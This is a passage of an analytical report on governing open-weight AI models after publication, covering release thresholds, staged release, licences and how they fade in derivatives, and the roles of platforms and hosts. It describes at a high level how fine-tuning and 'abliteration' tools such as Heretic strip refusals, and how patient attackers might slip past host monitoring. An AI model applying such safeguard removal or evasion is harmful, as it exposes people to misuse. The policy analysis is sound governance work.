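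Filtering seems to work best for specialised knowledge that comes from a limited set of documents. It works less well for general tendencies, such as writing abusive text, and it is unclear whether it can separate offensive hacking from defence. A further problem is that a model can gain dangerous capabilities in later training, as happened with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.AI released in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and every improvement came from later training. Z.AI had the model practise finding software vulnerabilities, and its ability to exploit them more than doubled on one test. The company says that cyber capability grew "faster than we expected".

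Filtering the original training data more would probably not have prevented this, because the model improved through practice. Z.AI could have left out the practice tasks, but that would have made the model less useful to defenders.

### How long added safeguards last

Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests and to suppress dangerous knowledge, and can try to make both safeguards resist later fine-tuning. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a small amount of further training can undo such safeguards within minutes. It rates filtering the training data and audits in which testers have full access to the weights among the most important precautions.

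Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident, as it did with GPT-3.5 Turbo. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on encyclopaedia text, the safeguards added after training quickly stopped working, but the filtered models gained none of the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

Casper and colleagues think the realistic aim is to make harmful fine-tuning sufficiently burdensome, since enough of it can undo any safeguard. Even weak safeguards restrain people who use a model without modifying it. But Tse and colleagues warn that some common tests make safeguards look more durable than they are. They also cite evidence that larger models have a wider gap between what they do with safeguards and what they can do without them. So if a developer relies on refusals to justify publishing a very large model, their removal matters more than it would for a smaller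 one.

### Lower thresholds for open weights

Tse and colleagues published their framework in November 2026. It is a joint work of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety and governance, and Z.AI, and it adapts an earlier framework whose safeguards mostly assumed that the developer still controlled access. The new one asks developers to weigh four things together:

- Deployment environment: where and under what oversight people will run the model. With open weights, this could be a hospital or somebody's bedroom.
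- Threat source: who or what could cause harm, including attackers, careless modifiers and faults in the model itself.
- Enabling capability: what a well-resourced group could get the model to do after fine-tuning it.
- Societal resilience: how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm, for example by patching software quickly or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

A model crosses the threshold when the first three together exceed what society can absorb. Publishing weights makes the environment harder to predict and lets more people modify the model, so the framework calls for a lower capability threshold than for a closed model. For example, a hacking ability that might be acceptable in a model protected by an account check and a filter could be unacceptable in a downloadable one.

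The framework sorts potential attackers by skill and money, from ordinary users who never alter weights up to groups with resources like the developer's own. One professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the modified weights, and then an ordinary user only has to download them. I think this is the best argument for the lower threshold, because a developer can't dismiss an attack as too difficult for most people if only one team has to succeed.

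The assessment puts a model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the remaining risk is broadly acceptable even for maliciously fine-tuned versions, and the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and monitoring. In the yellow zone, the developer should restrict access or release the model in stages. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. If a model turns out to belong in the red zone after publication, under the framework the developer can only leave the problem to the platforms, hosts and users around the model.

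The framework gives no figures for the lower thresholds and asks for an overall judgement, so two developers could reasonably put the same model in different zones. Resilience is also a difficult criterion to apply to weights that anyone in the world can download. A country that patches its hospitals' software within days might tolerate a model that would be disastrous for a country where patching takes a year, and the developer can't limit the release to the first country. It would be safer to judge by the least prepared places the model is likely to affect, but applying that standard strictly might rule out most strong open models.

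The developer also makes the judgement itself. Z.AI helped write the framework and competes by publishing strong models, so it has an interest in where the zones begin. The framework recommends outside audits for the most capable releases, but it is voluntary and gives auditors no power to stop a release.

### Releasing a model in stages

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards, and that it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, quoted in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying a weight release.

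Accounts of the release stages differ. Tse and colleagues describe testing by vetted partners, then wider access through Z.AI's service, then publication of the weights. But *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the model as already available to subscribers and API customers before the weights were released. eWeek reports that Z.AI reserved only the sensitive exploit features for vetted partners, which may explain part of the difference.

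Z.AI published the weights on 28 August, exactly two weeks after the announcement, as IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026) reported. The model card gives many benchmark scores but no results from the safety evaluation, so outsiders can't tell what Z.AI found or what would have made it wait longer. Z.AI may have had strict conditions for publishing and met them on time, or it may have chosen the date first.

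The two-week delay could still have given maintainers time to fix some of the more than 2,400 vulnerabilities that Z.AI's models had found in open-source software. But two weeks is a short time to fix that many flaws and get users to install the fixes.

Thinking Machines Lab proposed a more gradual approach in July. A developer would first let a limited group send requests to the model, and would give defenders early access so they could find and fix weaknesses. It could then let vetted defenders fine-tune the model on a hosted service and let vetted safety researchers study its internal workings. The public would get monitored access before anyone could download the weights. At each step, the developer would choose the most open option the evidence supported, and might never publish the weights.

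The hosted fine-tuning stage is a good idea because the developer can see what people do when they can alter the model, and can still stop them. Thinking Machines sells such a service, Tinker, so the proposal also suits its business. But monitored stages probably reveal too little about the most serious attackers, because someone who knows the weights will be released in a month has little reason to try anything alarming on a service that keeps logs.

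The company has not yet decided what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage or what should stop it, and plans to publish more detailed criteria. Inkling did not go through the full sequence. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported on 15 July, before the proposal appeared, that Inkling's full weights were already on Hugging Face. The company defends this by saying that Inkling was no more dangerous than models people could already download.

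### Marginal risk

That defence rests on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what other models and tools already allow. If an attacker can already download an equally capable model, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives honest users of its benefits. OpenAI used the same argument for gpt-oss and gave it more weight than in earlier releases because the company could not intervene after publication.

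How much a release adds to existing capabilities depends on what the developer measures and which models it compares. In Z.AI's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% at finding known vulnerabilities, against 80% for the open-weight Kimi K3. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities, it scored 54.4% against Kimi K3's 32.2%. The release therefore added little to open models' ability to find known vulnerabilities, but quite a lot to their ability to exploit them. It did not raise the best available capability, since OpenAI's closed GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5% on ExploitBench. But an attacker using a closed model has to get past filters and risks losing the account, so an open model with a lower score can still be more useful.

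Some evidence suggested that earlier open models were less dangerous than their reputation. In July, US and UK government institutes tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench's 41 tasks. It never managed to run code of its choosing on the target, the most serious result, while the strongest closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on 20 tasks on average. Kimi K3 looks safer as a result, but its low score also makes GLM-5.3's gain over it harder to dismiss.

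Small increases can also accumulate. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on some test, danger begins at 80, and developers treat an increase of three points as negligible. After ten releases that each add three points, an open model scores 80, yet every developer has passed its own marginal-risk test because each release became part of the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and want developers to consider absolute risk as well. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of whether the cumulative trend calls for a different release threshold.

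A developer's restraint often achieves little if a competitor publishes a similar model a month later, so marginal risk is a sensible way to judge the effect of one company's decision. But marginal risk can't set the point at which everyone should stop. That requires an absolute limit that several developers accept. A red zone could serve as that limit if developers agreed on where it began.

### What fingerprints and watermarks tell the developer

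Before release, a developer can also prepare ways to recognise its model later. A fingerprint is a distinctive trait that lets investigators work out which model a derivative came from. A watermark is a signal the developer deliberately puts into the weights or the model's text. Both could restore a little of the feedback a developer loses when it publishes the weights.

If a company presented an altered copy of GLM-5.3 as a new model, a fingerprint might reveal this to anyone able to test the model. A watermark might let investigators link a large batch of fraudulent emails to a model. Neither method would identify the sender or show what people did with private copies. The developer couldn't use a fingerprint to switch off a derivative, though it could help persuade a platform to remove one.

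People can evade both methods with some effort, but the UK AI Security Institute compares tracing models to fingerprinting in criminal investigations, which is useful even though some criminals wear gloves. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to build these methods into their systems. A platform that checked every upload could tell a developer which public derivatives of its model existed, and whether a dangerous one had reappeared under another name.

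Developers can also look for indirect signs of misuse, such as incident reports and abuse of similar models that they or others host. Z.AI, for example, can watch how customers misuse GLM-5.3 on its own service and guess that people with private copies are trying the same things. This guess is least reliable for the most careful attackers, who have the strongest reason to run the model themselves.

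## Licences and usage policies after publication

A developer that recognises its model in somebody else's product can't switch the product off, but may be able to object that it breaks the model's licence. The licence sets out what people may do with the weights, and some developers add a usage policy that lists forbidden uses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that such a policy "is a document, not a control" once the weights are public.

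A licence can influence what people do, but it stops a harmful use only if its terms cover that use and bind the user. The developer must also discover the breach, identify who is responsible, and have a remedy that ends the use, either because the user complies or because someone else can force them to stop.

### Permissive and restrictive terms

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence. DeepSeek's terms are close to the equally common MIT licence, as *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) notes. Both licences let people use, alter and pass on the work with few conditions.

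Apache 2.0 does not restrict what people use the work for. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) argues that the licence leaves no legal room for such limits, because it grants broad rights unconditionally and lists all the conditions for redistributing the work. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, rejects licences that exclude particular fields of work. If a weapons maker fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to plan air strikes, it would not breach Apache 2.0, so OpenAI could not use the licence against it. A separate usage policy might not help either, because the licence would already have granted the permission that the policy was meant to withdraw.

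Meta's licence for its Llama models restricts how they can be used. The Open Source Initiative, in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source*, objects to Meta calling the models open source. The usage policy, as GZERO Media quotes it, prohibits "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" and espionage. Under Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*, anyone who accesses the model accepts the terms. Meta may end the agreement after any breach, and the user must then "delete and cease use of the Llama Materials". ConductAtlas points out that users get no time to fix a breach, so a company could lose its rights immediately.

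The weapons maker would be breaking these terms, but Meta would have to rely on it to delete the model and could not check that it had. Meta would probably never hear about the breach. In the Llama 4 policy, which ScanCode LicenseDB reproduces, Meta asks the public to report violations through GitHub and online forms. That might work for a chatbot with thousands of users, but few people outside the weapons maker would see its planning tool.

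The share of models with licences that restrict behaviour rose from almost nothing to over 20% in the 18 months from mid-2022, according to research cited in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025). Meta has since released its newer Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no such restrictions and so gives Meta no grounds to object to military use. Willison welcomed this as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. The substance of the Llama licence was still the same in August 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026).

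### How restrictions disappear from derivatives

A restriction can also get lost when people modify a model. A fine-tuned model automatically keeps most of the original's abilities, but the licence is a separate text that the modifier has to copy or restate. Some licences require this. Google's Gemma terms, quoted in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), oblige anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement.

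Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, measured how often restrictions stay visible. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 direct links between a model and one made from it. These links include fine-tuning, merging several models into one, and quantisation, which compresses the weights. The researchers then used a program to search the licences for prohibitions on harmful use. In a test on 200 licences that a person and a language model had classified, the program found 91% of the licences with such restrictions, and 96% of those it flagged had them.

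One study followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models at the top of their family trees, up to ten generations away. The share of descendants that still showed a restriction halved every 1.31 generations, a loss of about two-fifths per generation. The losses were large among derivatives of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

Xu and colleagues also assessed whether an outsider could tell from public records which terms apply to a descendant. The most common obstacle is that the model has no recognisable licence. In other cases, an ancestor's licence is missing or somebody has merged models with conflicting terms. An outsider could identify the terms for only 38% of models one step from a source. That share rose above half at some of the next three steps, then fell to 26% at six steps and 9% at seven. The researchers define the governance horizon as the depth at which the share drops below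 20%, which puts it at seven steps. The 20% threshold is their choice, but 10% gives the same horizon and 30% gives six steps.

Most direct derivatives already fail the test, so a horizon of seven steps is less reassuring than it sounds. A model can also pass when its licence plainly contradicts its parent's terms, because passing means only that somebody could spot the conflict. For example, a model can pass while declaring an MIT licence even if the parent's terms forbid military use and apply to derivatives.

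The study covers public evidence, not whether the terms are legally binding, and a legal duty does not expire after seven steps. A developer might still be able to enforce terms that a modifier failed to pass on, but a firm that downloads a sixth-generation derivative in good faith cannot easily obey terms it cannot find.

Ordinary software seems to keep its licence terms somewhat better than models do. Xu and colleagues followed packages in the main Python software library that used the GPL, which requires derivative works to keep the same terms. On a scale where 1 is the most restrictive, average restrictiveness fell to 0.42 within two steps and then roughly levelled off. They think this is because packages list their dependencies in a machine-readable form. The explanation is plausible, but their scale for software and their test for models measure different things.

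They also simulated ways to fill in missing licences. Making derivatives inherit their parents' terms did not change the horizon when the rule applied to fewer than half of the affected models, partly because many of these had no ancestor with terms to inherit. Requiring every model to declare a licence, with restrictive terms as the fallback, worked better. When this rule applied to 75% of the affected models, the average horizon moved to about 20 steps, though individual simulations varied from 8 to more than 30. However, the fallback would impose restrictions on some models whose creators never wanted any.

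### From models to applications

Even fewer restrictions survive when developers build a model into an application. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced 232,270 chains from a dataset through a model on Hugging Face to an application on GitHub. Where every part of the chain had a recognisable licence, AI-specific licences such as Llama's survived only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, while permissive licences survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time. StarCoder's licence restricts how the code-writing model can be used, but 314 of the 321 StarCoder applications with a recognisable licence had dropped that licence.

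An earlier study, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025), estimated the survival rate for AI licences at 0.4%. By either estimate, almost no applications keep the licence terms.

These numbers probably overstate how many developers are breaking a licence. An MIT label on an application may cover only the code its developer wrote, while the model keeps its own terms on Hugging Face. Jewitt and colleagues compared labels, not full legal texts, and could include only models with declared training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. Even so, users can lose information about restrictions. A hospital that installed such an application might see an MIT label and not know that the model's terms ban its use for medical decision-making.

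### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In June 2024, six Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a military chatbot they had built on an early version of Llama. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Chinese army's leading research body, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024). The researchers hoped to use ChatBIT for intelligence analysis, planning, training and command decisions.

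Meta's terms clearly prohibited this. There is no public sign that Meta knew about it before Reuters read the paper and asked for comment. Reuters published its report on 1 November, more than four months after the paper came out. If the researchers had kept their work secret, Meta might never have found out.

The users were easy to identify because they had put their names on the paper. Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, said that any use by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". But Reuters reported that Meta had limited ways of enforcing its terms because the models were public (Daily Maverick, 2024). Meta could have ended the researchers' licence and told them to delete the model, but they could have ignored it. A lawsuit would probably have needed a Chinese court to act against China's own military researchers.

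A Meta spokesperson quoted by the Ghanaian Times called the role of a "single, and outdated, version" of an American model irrelevant, given how much China was already investing in AI. That is a fair point about the harm, which was probably small, but it does not defend the usage policy, because Meta would have been just as powerless if the researchers had used its best model. Meta revised its rules on military use after the report, according to Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta's AI Technology for Military Purposes*.

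### Meta's notice to the Heretic project

Meta had more success in May 2026 with the Heretic Free Software Project, whose software removes refusals from language models. A company acting for Meta emailed the project a legal notice. The project then deleted all its Llama derivatives from the repositories it controlled, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. This time the models were on public sites, Meta's representative knew where to send the notice, and the project chose to comply.

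The removal covered only Heretic's own uploads. AI-RADAR's *Meta's Legal Notice and Heretic's Response* reports that the project also set up a mirror on Codeberg, a hosting site based in Germany, and started work on keeping its models available without depending on any one provider. These steps might make another notice less effective.

It is also unclear whether Meta was enforcing a safety rule. Both accounts rely on the project's own statement, and neither identifies the term Meta invoked. Meta may have objected to the missing refusals, or to something minor, such as how the project named or labelled its models.

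Developers can also send an infringement notice to the site that hosts the files. In March 2023 GitHub applied Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement* (2023) to an entire network of 403 repositories because Meta alleged that all or most of the copies infringed its rights as much as the original did.

### Where licences work

Licences work best against large companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose. Fortune (2023) reported that Llama 2's licence required any organisation with more than 700 million monthly users just before the model's release to get separate permission from Meta. Few companies are that large, and none could easily hide a popular product built on Llama. Their lawyers would probably read the licence before engineers built anything, so a breach might never occur. Llama 4's licence withholds rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text,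 from companies based in the European Union, and a European bank would probably comply without any prompting.

Businesses do react to licence terms, sometimes by switching to another product. Jewitt and colleagues give the example of Terraform, a tool for managing cloud infrastructure. After its owner changed the licence, more than 140 companies switched to an alternative version, OpenTofu, within six weeks. A company that dislikes Llama's terms can likewise use gpt-oss.

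Restrictive terms can also support a claim in court. Jewitt and colleagues cite a Court of Milan ruling that breaking the conditions of one open-source software licence removes the permission retroactively, which turns commercial distribution into infringement. A developer could try the same argument against a company that built its model into a product the licence forbids and sold it. If the model were released under Apache 2.0, the developer could not base that claim on how the company used it.

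The argument is less certain for weights than for software. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) describes applying open-source licences to model weights as actively debated, and whether copyright protects numbers produced by an automated training process is unsettled. A developer can avoid that question by suing for breach of contract, but must then show that the user agreed to the contract. This is harder if the user got the weights from somebody else, perhaps under the wrong licence.

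Use restrictions also burden honest users. A cautious hospital may turn down a useful model because one clause is ambiguous, while a fraudster already willing to break the criminal law has little reason to obey a licence. Terms aimed at a few large companies, like Llama's user limit, largely avoid this problem. A long list of forbidden uses is harder to justify unless the developer is prepared to look for breaches and sue over them.

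## Platforms, hosts and users who can act on open-weight models

A developer that can't enforce its licence has to rely on others who can still act on the model. Once the weights are public, these may include the site that hosts the download, companies that run the model for paying customers or rent out computers, and anyone who builds a product with it. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies and civil society groups, recommends dividing the work of reducing risk among these parties in its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2024).

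*Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* (Srikumar, Chmielinski and Chang, 2024), which followed a workshop with GitHub in April 2024, lists 15 measures and matches them to developers, modifiers, hosting services and application developers. One of its examples is sexual images of real people made without consent. A developer can screen its training data for harmful material, and a modifier can add filters. A hosting service can remove models built to make such images, an application developer can let users report them, and social networks can limit their spread. Nobody is in charge of the whole chain, and the paper cites studies suggesting that responsibility can get lost as a result.

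The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) encountered the same uncertainty when it held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants asked who should monitor AI systems, who should remedy incidents, and "If anything is found, who can act on it?" One participant called open-weight models "harder to monitor and impossible to retract". These are practitioners' opinions, not measurements, but the answer to who can act differs for each party that handles a published model.

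### Distribution platforms

A distribution platform such as Hugging Face or ModelScope can refuse a file, restrict access to it or delete it. *Responsibility follows control* adds that the platform decides what to display about a model's origin and which security checks to run on uploaded files. Srikumar and colleagues mention milder steps, such as warning the uploader, asking for changes, or keeping a model out of search results and recommendations. Hiding a model may sometimes work better than deleting it, because fewer people find it and the uploader has less reason to post it elsewhere.

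The platform can see the file, its description and the uploader's account, but not what anyone does with the model after downloading it. Srikumar and colleagues point out that enforcement depends on logins, so it works better on people who upload models than on people who download them.

A gate that requires only a username and an email address is easy to get around, because someone the developer has turned away can try again with a new address. The gate also protects only one page, so if someone with access posts an ungated copy under another name, the platform can't act until somebody notices it.

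Platforms could review models before publishing them, but Srikumar and colleagues see two difficulties. People who develop models in public upload new versions constantly, and reviewing everything in advance might turn a neutral platform into a publisher. A platform could ease the first problem by reviewing only the most capable or most popular models. The second is harder to solve because a platform that has approved a model may find it more difficult to deny responsibility for it later.

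The number of models also makes it hard for platforms to enforce their rules. Casper and colleagues write that platforms can struggle to find and remove models that break the rules, and that thousands of new ones may arrive in a day. Tracing derivatives across a whole platform would take millions of comparisons with current methods, most of which can't handle models made by merging several others. Platforms therefore depend heavily on complaints.

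### Hugging Face's rules and removals

Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* bases its content rules on consent, both to what users see and to how content represents people. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* records that the platform bans outright sexual material involving minors and anything illegal. Uploaders must reduce the risks before they post content that someone could use to generate child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material.

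According to ConductAtlas, Hugging Face can act immediately on clear violations and can close the uploader's account, which cuts the user off from everything they host on the site. That is a serious threat to a company with twenty models there, but hardly any threat to someone who opened an account that morning.

According to ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, an uploader can contest Hugging Face's removal of a file over a copyright complaint. The complainant then has 14 US business days to start legal action before Hugging Face may restore the file.

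These are strong powers, but Hugging Face has used them unevenly. While Joe Biden was US president, it removed several models that could make the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, appear to sing. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of Biden stayed up. A co-founder who removed one of the Xi models said that impersonation without consent broke the site's rules, which would seem to apply equally to Biden. China was blocking Hugging Face at the time, so the company may have had another reason to act.

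In another case, a journalist found models on Hugging Face for making sexual deepfakes of celebrities, including teenagers. The journalist sent the company links to the models, but it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. The partial removal is hard to excuse, because the company did not have to find the models itself.

The research group AI Forensics tested nine image-editing tools on Hugging Face. Seven produced fake nude images without any attempt to bypass their safeguards, according to an AI-written summary in OECD's *Hugging Face AI Models Used for Generating Non-Consensual Deepfake Nudes* (2026). The findings prompted EU and UK regulators to look into the matter.

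Journalists and campaigners found these cases by looking for failures, so the cases can't show how many bad models Hugging Face removes without publicity. But they suggest that it often acts only after someone outside the company has found the models.

Commercial pressure can be more effective than a complaint. In May 2025 Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models of real people after pressure from the payment processors it relied on to take money. Payment companies don't appear on the Partnership on AI's map.

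Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before it removed their models. Users organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and reposted over 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. If Civitai had removed everything at once, users would have saved fewer copies, but it would have been unfair to uploaders who had followed the old rules. A joint ban by both sites would have worked better than either choice, though people would still have kept their private copies.

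### Models with their refusals removed

Abliteration edits a model's weights so that it stops refusing requests. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a story from the US radio network NPR on Michigan Public's site. Casper's talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, which appears to date from late 2025, counts about 7,000. Casper searched Hugging Face for "uncensored" or "abliterated", so that count also includes models altered in other ways. The lower figure in 2026 therefore doesn't mean that the number has fallen.

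Both figures are rough. A search by name can count several versions of the same model separately, and it misses altered models whose names don't indicate the alteration. It also doesn't test whether the alteration worked. If the 7,000 figure is about right, these models made up around one in 300 of the 2.1 million repositories that Xu and colleagues recorded on Hugging Face in October 2025. That share is a poor measure of harm, because one popular model could do more harm than thousands that nobody downloads.

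The tenfold rise since 2024 is more informative, and better tools probably explain much of it. Heretic, the software whose makers received Meta's legal notice, requires a user to type only two lines and can finish in a few minutes.

It isn't clear that Hugging Face should delete abliterated models. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that they help with cybersecurity research and with catching criminals. Police may also use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Hugging Face's recorded bans concern particular kinds of harmful content, while an abliterated model is usually general-purpose and produces such content only when asked. Thousands of these models remain easy to find, so the company presumably allows most of them.

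Deleting them would stop some casual users but would do much less against anyone willing to download the original model and run Heretic on it. Heretic's developer, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, is already preparing for such removals. Hugging Face would probably achieve more by concentrating on models specially trained to produce abuse, because those take more work to replace.

### Inference hosts

An inference host has most of the controls that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Without the developer's help, it can check who its customers are, filter requests and answers, keep logs, close accounts, and replace a faulty model with a corrected one for all its users.

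Suppose a gang uses gpt-oss through a host to write letters that trick pensioners into sending money. OpenAI can't see the letters, but the host could notice thousands of nearly identical requests from one account and suspend it the same day. For this reason, Srikumar and colleagues think companies offering online inference should monitor use directly and enforce their terms.

The hosts' published terms mostly give them rights to act against misuse, and far fewer duties to do so. On Bedrock, AWS applies the same policy to open-weight models as to closed ones and may suspend customers who break it. Thinking Machines Lab and Hugging Face have similar rights over accounts on their services, and Thinking Machines Lab's terms permit monitoring without requiring it. Someone planning misuse could learn from these terms what each company forbids, but not how likely it is to detect a violation.

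The developer of an open model also has little influence over the host. Anthropic could make AWS keep Fable 5 traffic for 30 days because AWS couldn't offer the model without Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI can't use the Apache 2.0 licence on gpt-oss to demand the same, because the licence lets anyone host the model without OpenAI's permission.

There is little evidence about what hosts actually do. Rao and colleagues report one participant's view that many organisations don't check whether people fine-tune models to generate child sexual abuse material. They also cite research that found little public information about how developers respond when users break their policies. The AI Forensics test is closer to an audit, but it covered only image tools on one site. There doesn't seem to be a comparable test that sends the same abusive requests to several hosts of large language models and records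 which ones block them or close the account. Such a test would be fairly cheap and much more useful than another comparison of terms.

Hosts have commercial reasons to be lax as well as strict. A host could lose its large customers over a scandal, but monitoring costs money, and many businesses choose a host because it promises not to read their data. Rao and colleagues note that logs may contain personal information that a company can't legally share without consent.

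Srikumar and colleagues draw a comparison with encrypted messaging, where studies have found that services can reduce some abuse without reading messages. A host could similarly act on reports from victims, stolen payment cards or a sudden jump in traffic. This would catch careless attackers but would probably miss a patient one who pays on time and asks for one small piece of a hacking tool each day.

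The greatest weakness of control by hosts is that customers can easily change host. Someone banned by Anthropic loses Claude, at least until they find another way in, but a customer banned by a host can get the same open model from a competitor, and it will behave in much the same way. After Microsoft withdrew WizardLM-2, both OctoAI and DeepInfra offered it. One lax host, including one in another country serving a Chinese model, therefore matters more to a determined attacker than the strictness of most others.

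Hosts could partly solve this by warning one another about abusive customers, as banks do about fraud. A false accusation would then do more damage, because an honest company could lose access everywhere at once. Before relying on each other's warnings, hosts would need to give customers some way to appeal.

### Companies that only rent out computing power

A provider is not an inference host for customers who rent machines and install the model themselves, even if it also runs a hosting service. AWS, for example, sells access to models through Bedrock but also rents out machines on which customers can run almost any software.

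A company that rents out machines knows who is paying and how much power they use. It often doesn't know which model a customer has installed and normally can't see the requests. It can turn the machines off, but that would also stop everything else the customer runs on them. In terms of Leveson's control loop, the company has a powerful control action but almost no feedback about when to use it.

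A computing provider could learn more about how its machines are used by looking inside them. But hospitals and banks rent machines expecting that the provider won't do this, and violating that expectation to look for misused AI models would be a very large sacrifice. It seems more reasonable to expect providers to check the identity of customers who rent a lot of computing power and to respond quickly to well-supported complaints. Srikumar and colleagues include computing providers such as Nvidia, AWS and CoreWeave in their map but assign them none of the 15 measures.

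These providers become more important as models get larger. Schwartz told NPR that anyone with the internet and a $400 laptop can now remove a model's safeguards, but no such laptop could run a model with a trillion weights at a useful speed. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced groups, because serving and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and skill. Some of those groups will rent machines from a provider that can cut them off, but others can buy their own.

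### Modifiers and deployers

A modifier can test its derivative, repair safeguards that fine-tuning has damaged, and add new ones. If it then publishes the derivative, it loses control of that model just as the original developer lost control of the first. Some modifiers remove safeguards on purpose, so giving modifiers more responsibility helps only with those who want to behave responsibly.

Deployers, the organisations that put a model to use, are often in a better position to act. Suppose a regional newspaper installs an open model on its own server to correct spelling, suggest headlines and tidy up old web pages. The newspaper decides which tools the model can use, and if it keeps logs, it can read every request and answer.

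Permissions are a platform's strongest protection. *Responsibility follows control* gives the example of an AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks) that proposes to delete an article. The publishing software determines whether the agent may delete anything, whether an editor can undo the deletion, and whether it is recorded. If the agent has no permission to delete, the article stays in place even when the model wrongly tries to remove it. This protection doesn't depend on the model's training or on anything its developer does.

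The newspaper can also require an editor to approve each deletion. This works well for five deletions a day, but with five thousand, the editor would probably start clicking "approve" without reading. Rao and colleagues cite the concern that people can't keep up with the speed and complexity of AI systems. It would be better to require approval only for changes that are hard to reverse and let the agent correct spelling by itself.

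The newspaper can also add a guard model, which filters requests and answers as the classifiers on closed services do. Several developers publish guard models that anyone can use, including Qwen3Guard, Granite Guardian and NemoGuard. Readers who use a chatbot on the newspaper's website can't turn the guard model off, though a malicious deployer can. Tse and colleagues also see guard models as a way to prevent accidents and give deployers a starting point for their own safeguards.

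Organizations that can monitor AI systems may still do it poorly. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about the cost of monitoring, the shortage of qualified staff and the difficulty of collecting logs from systems spread over many machines. A newspaper with two technical staff, for example, might keep complete logs but never review them. Participants also pointed out that employees may use AI services through personal accounts, which their employer can't see.

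Deployers have good reason to prevent mistakes, because they lose money and customers when their products fail. Srikumar and colleagues distinguish such reckless or uninformed use from deliberate misuse, and suggest that product safety rules should cover both. Permissions, approval and guard models deal mostly with recklessness, because a newspaper owner who wanted to use the model to harass a politician would change the permissions.

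### Why corrected versions reach only some users

Tse and colleagues point out that corrected weights help only the people who choose to install them. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many do.

Ordinary open-source software projects face the same problem but have better practices for handling it. *Responsibility follows control* describes how the security team for Drupal, a program for building websites, keeps a reported flaw private until a fix is ready. The team then publishes the fix with a warning that tells site owners to upgrade. Attackers can read the warning too, so a site that doesn't upgrade may be in more danger after the warning than before it.

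Model developers could copy much of this, but replacing a model is harder than installing most security fixes. A software fix may change a few lines, while new weights can change how the model answers any question, so the newspaper would have to test its headlines and page edits again. It would also have to repeat any fine-tuning it had done on its own articles. A small organisation might reasonably decide that fixing a rare fault isn't worth the trouble.

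Hosts can get corrected weights to users faster. If a host with 10,000 customers replaces the old weights with the corrected ones, all of those customers get the correction that day. But customers dislike models that change without warning, so hosts often offer the new version separately, as AWS does on Bedrock. A sensible compromise would be to give customers notice and then retire the faulty version, with less notice for more serious faults.

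Adoption also depends on whom the fault harms. If outsiders can trick a newspaper's model into revealing confidential sources, the newspaper has a strong reason to install a correction. If the fault is that the model gives good instructions for making a weapon, the users most likely to misuse them also have the most reason to keep the old version. Even if 99% of users updated, the remaining 1% could include nearly everyone the correction was meant to stop.

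Corrections therefore work well for accidents but poorly for misuse. Developers should still publish them, since accidents are probably much more common, but shouldn't rely on a later correction when deciding whether a dangerous ability is safe to release.

### People who run the model themselves

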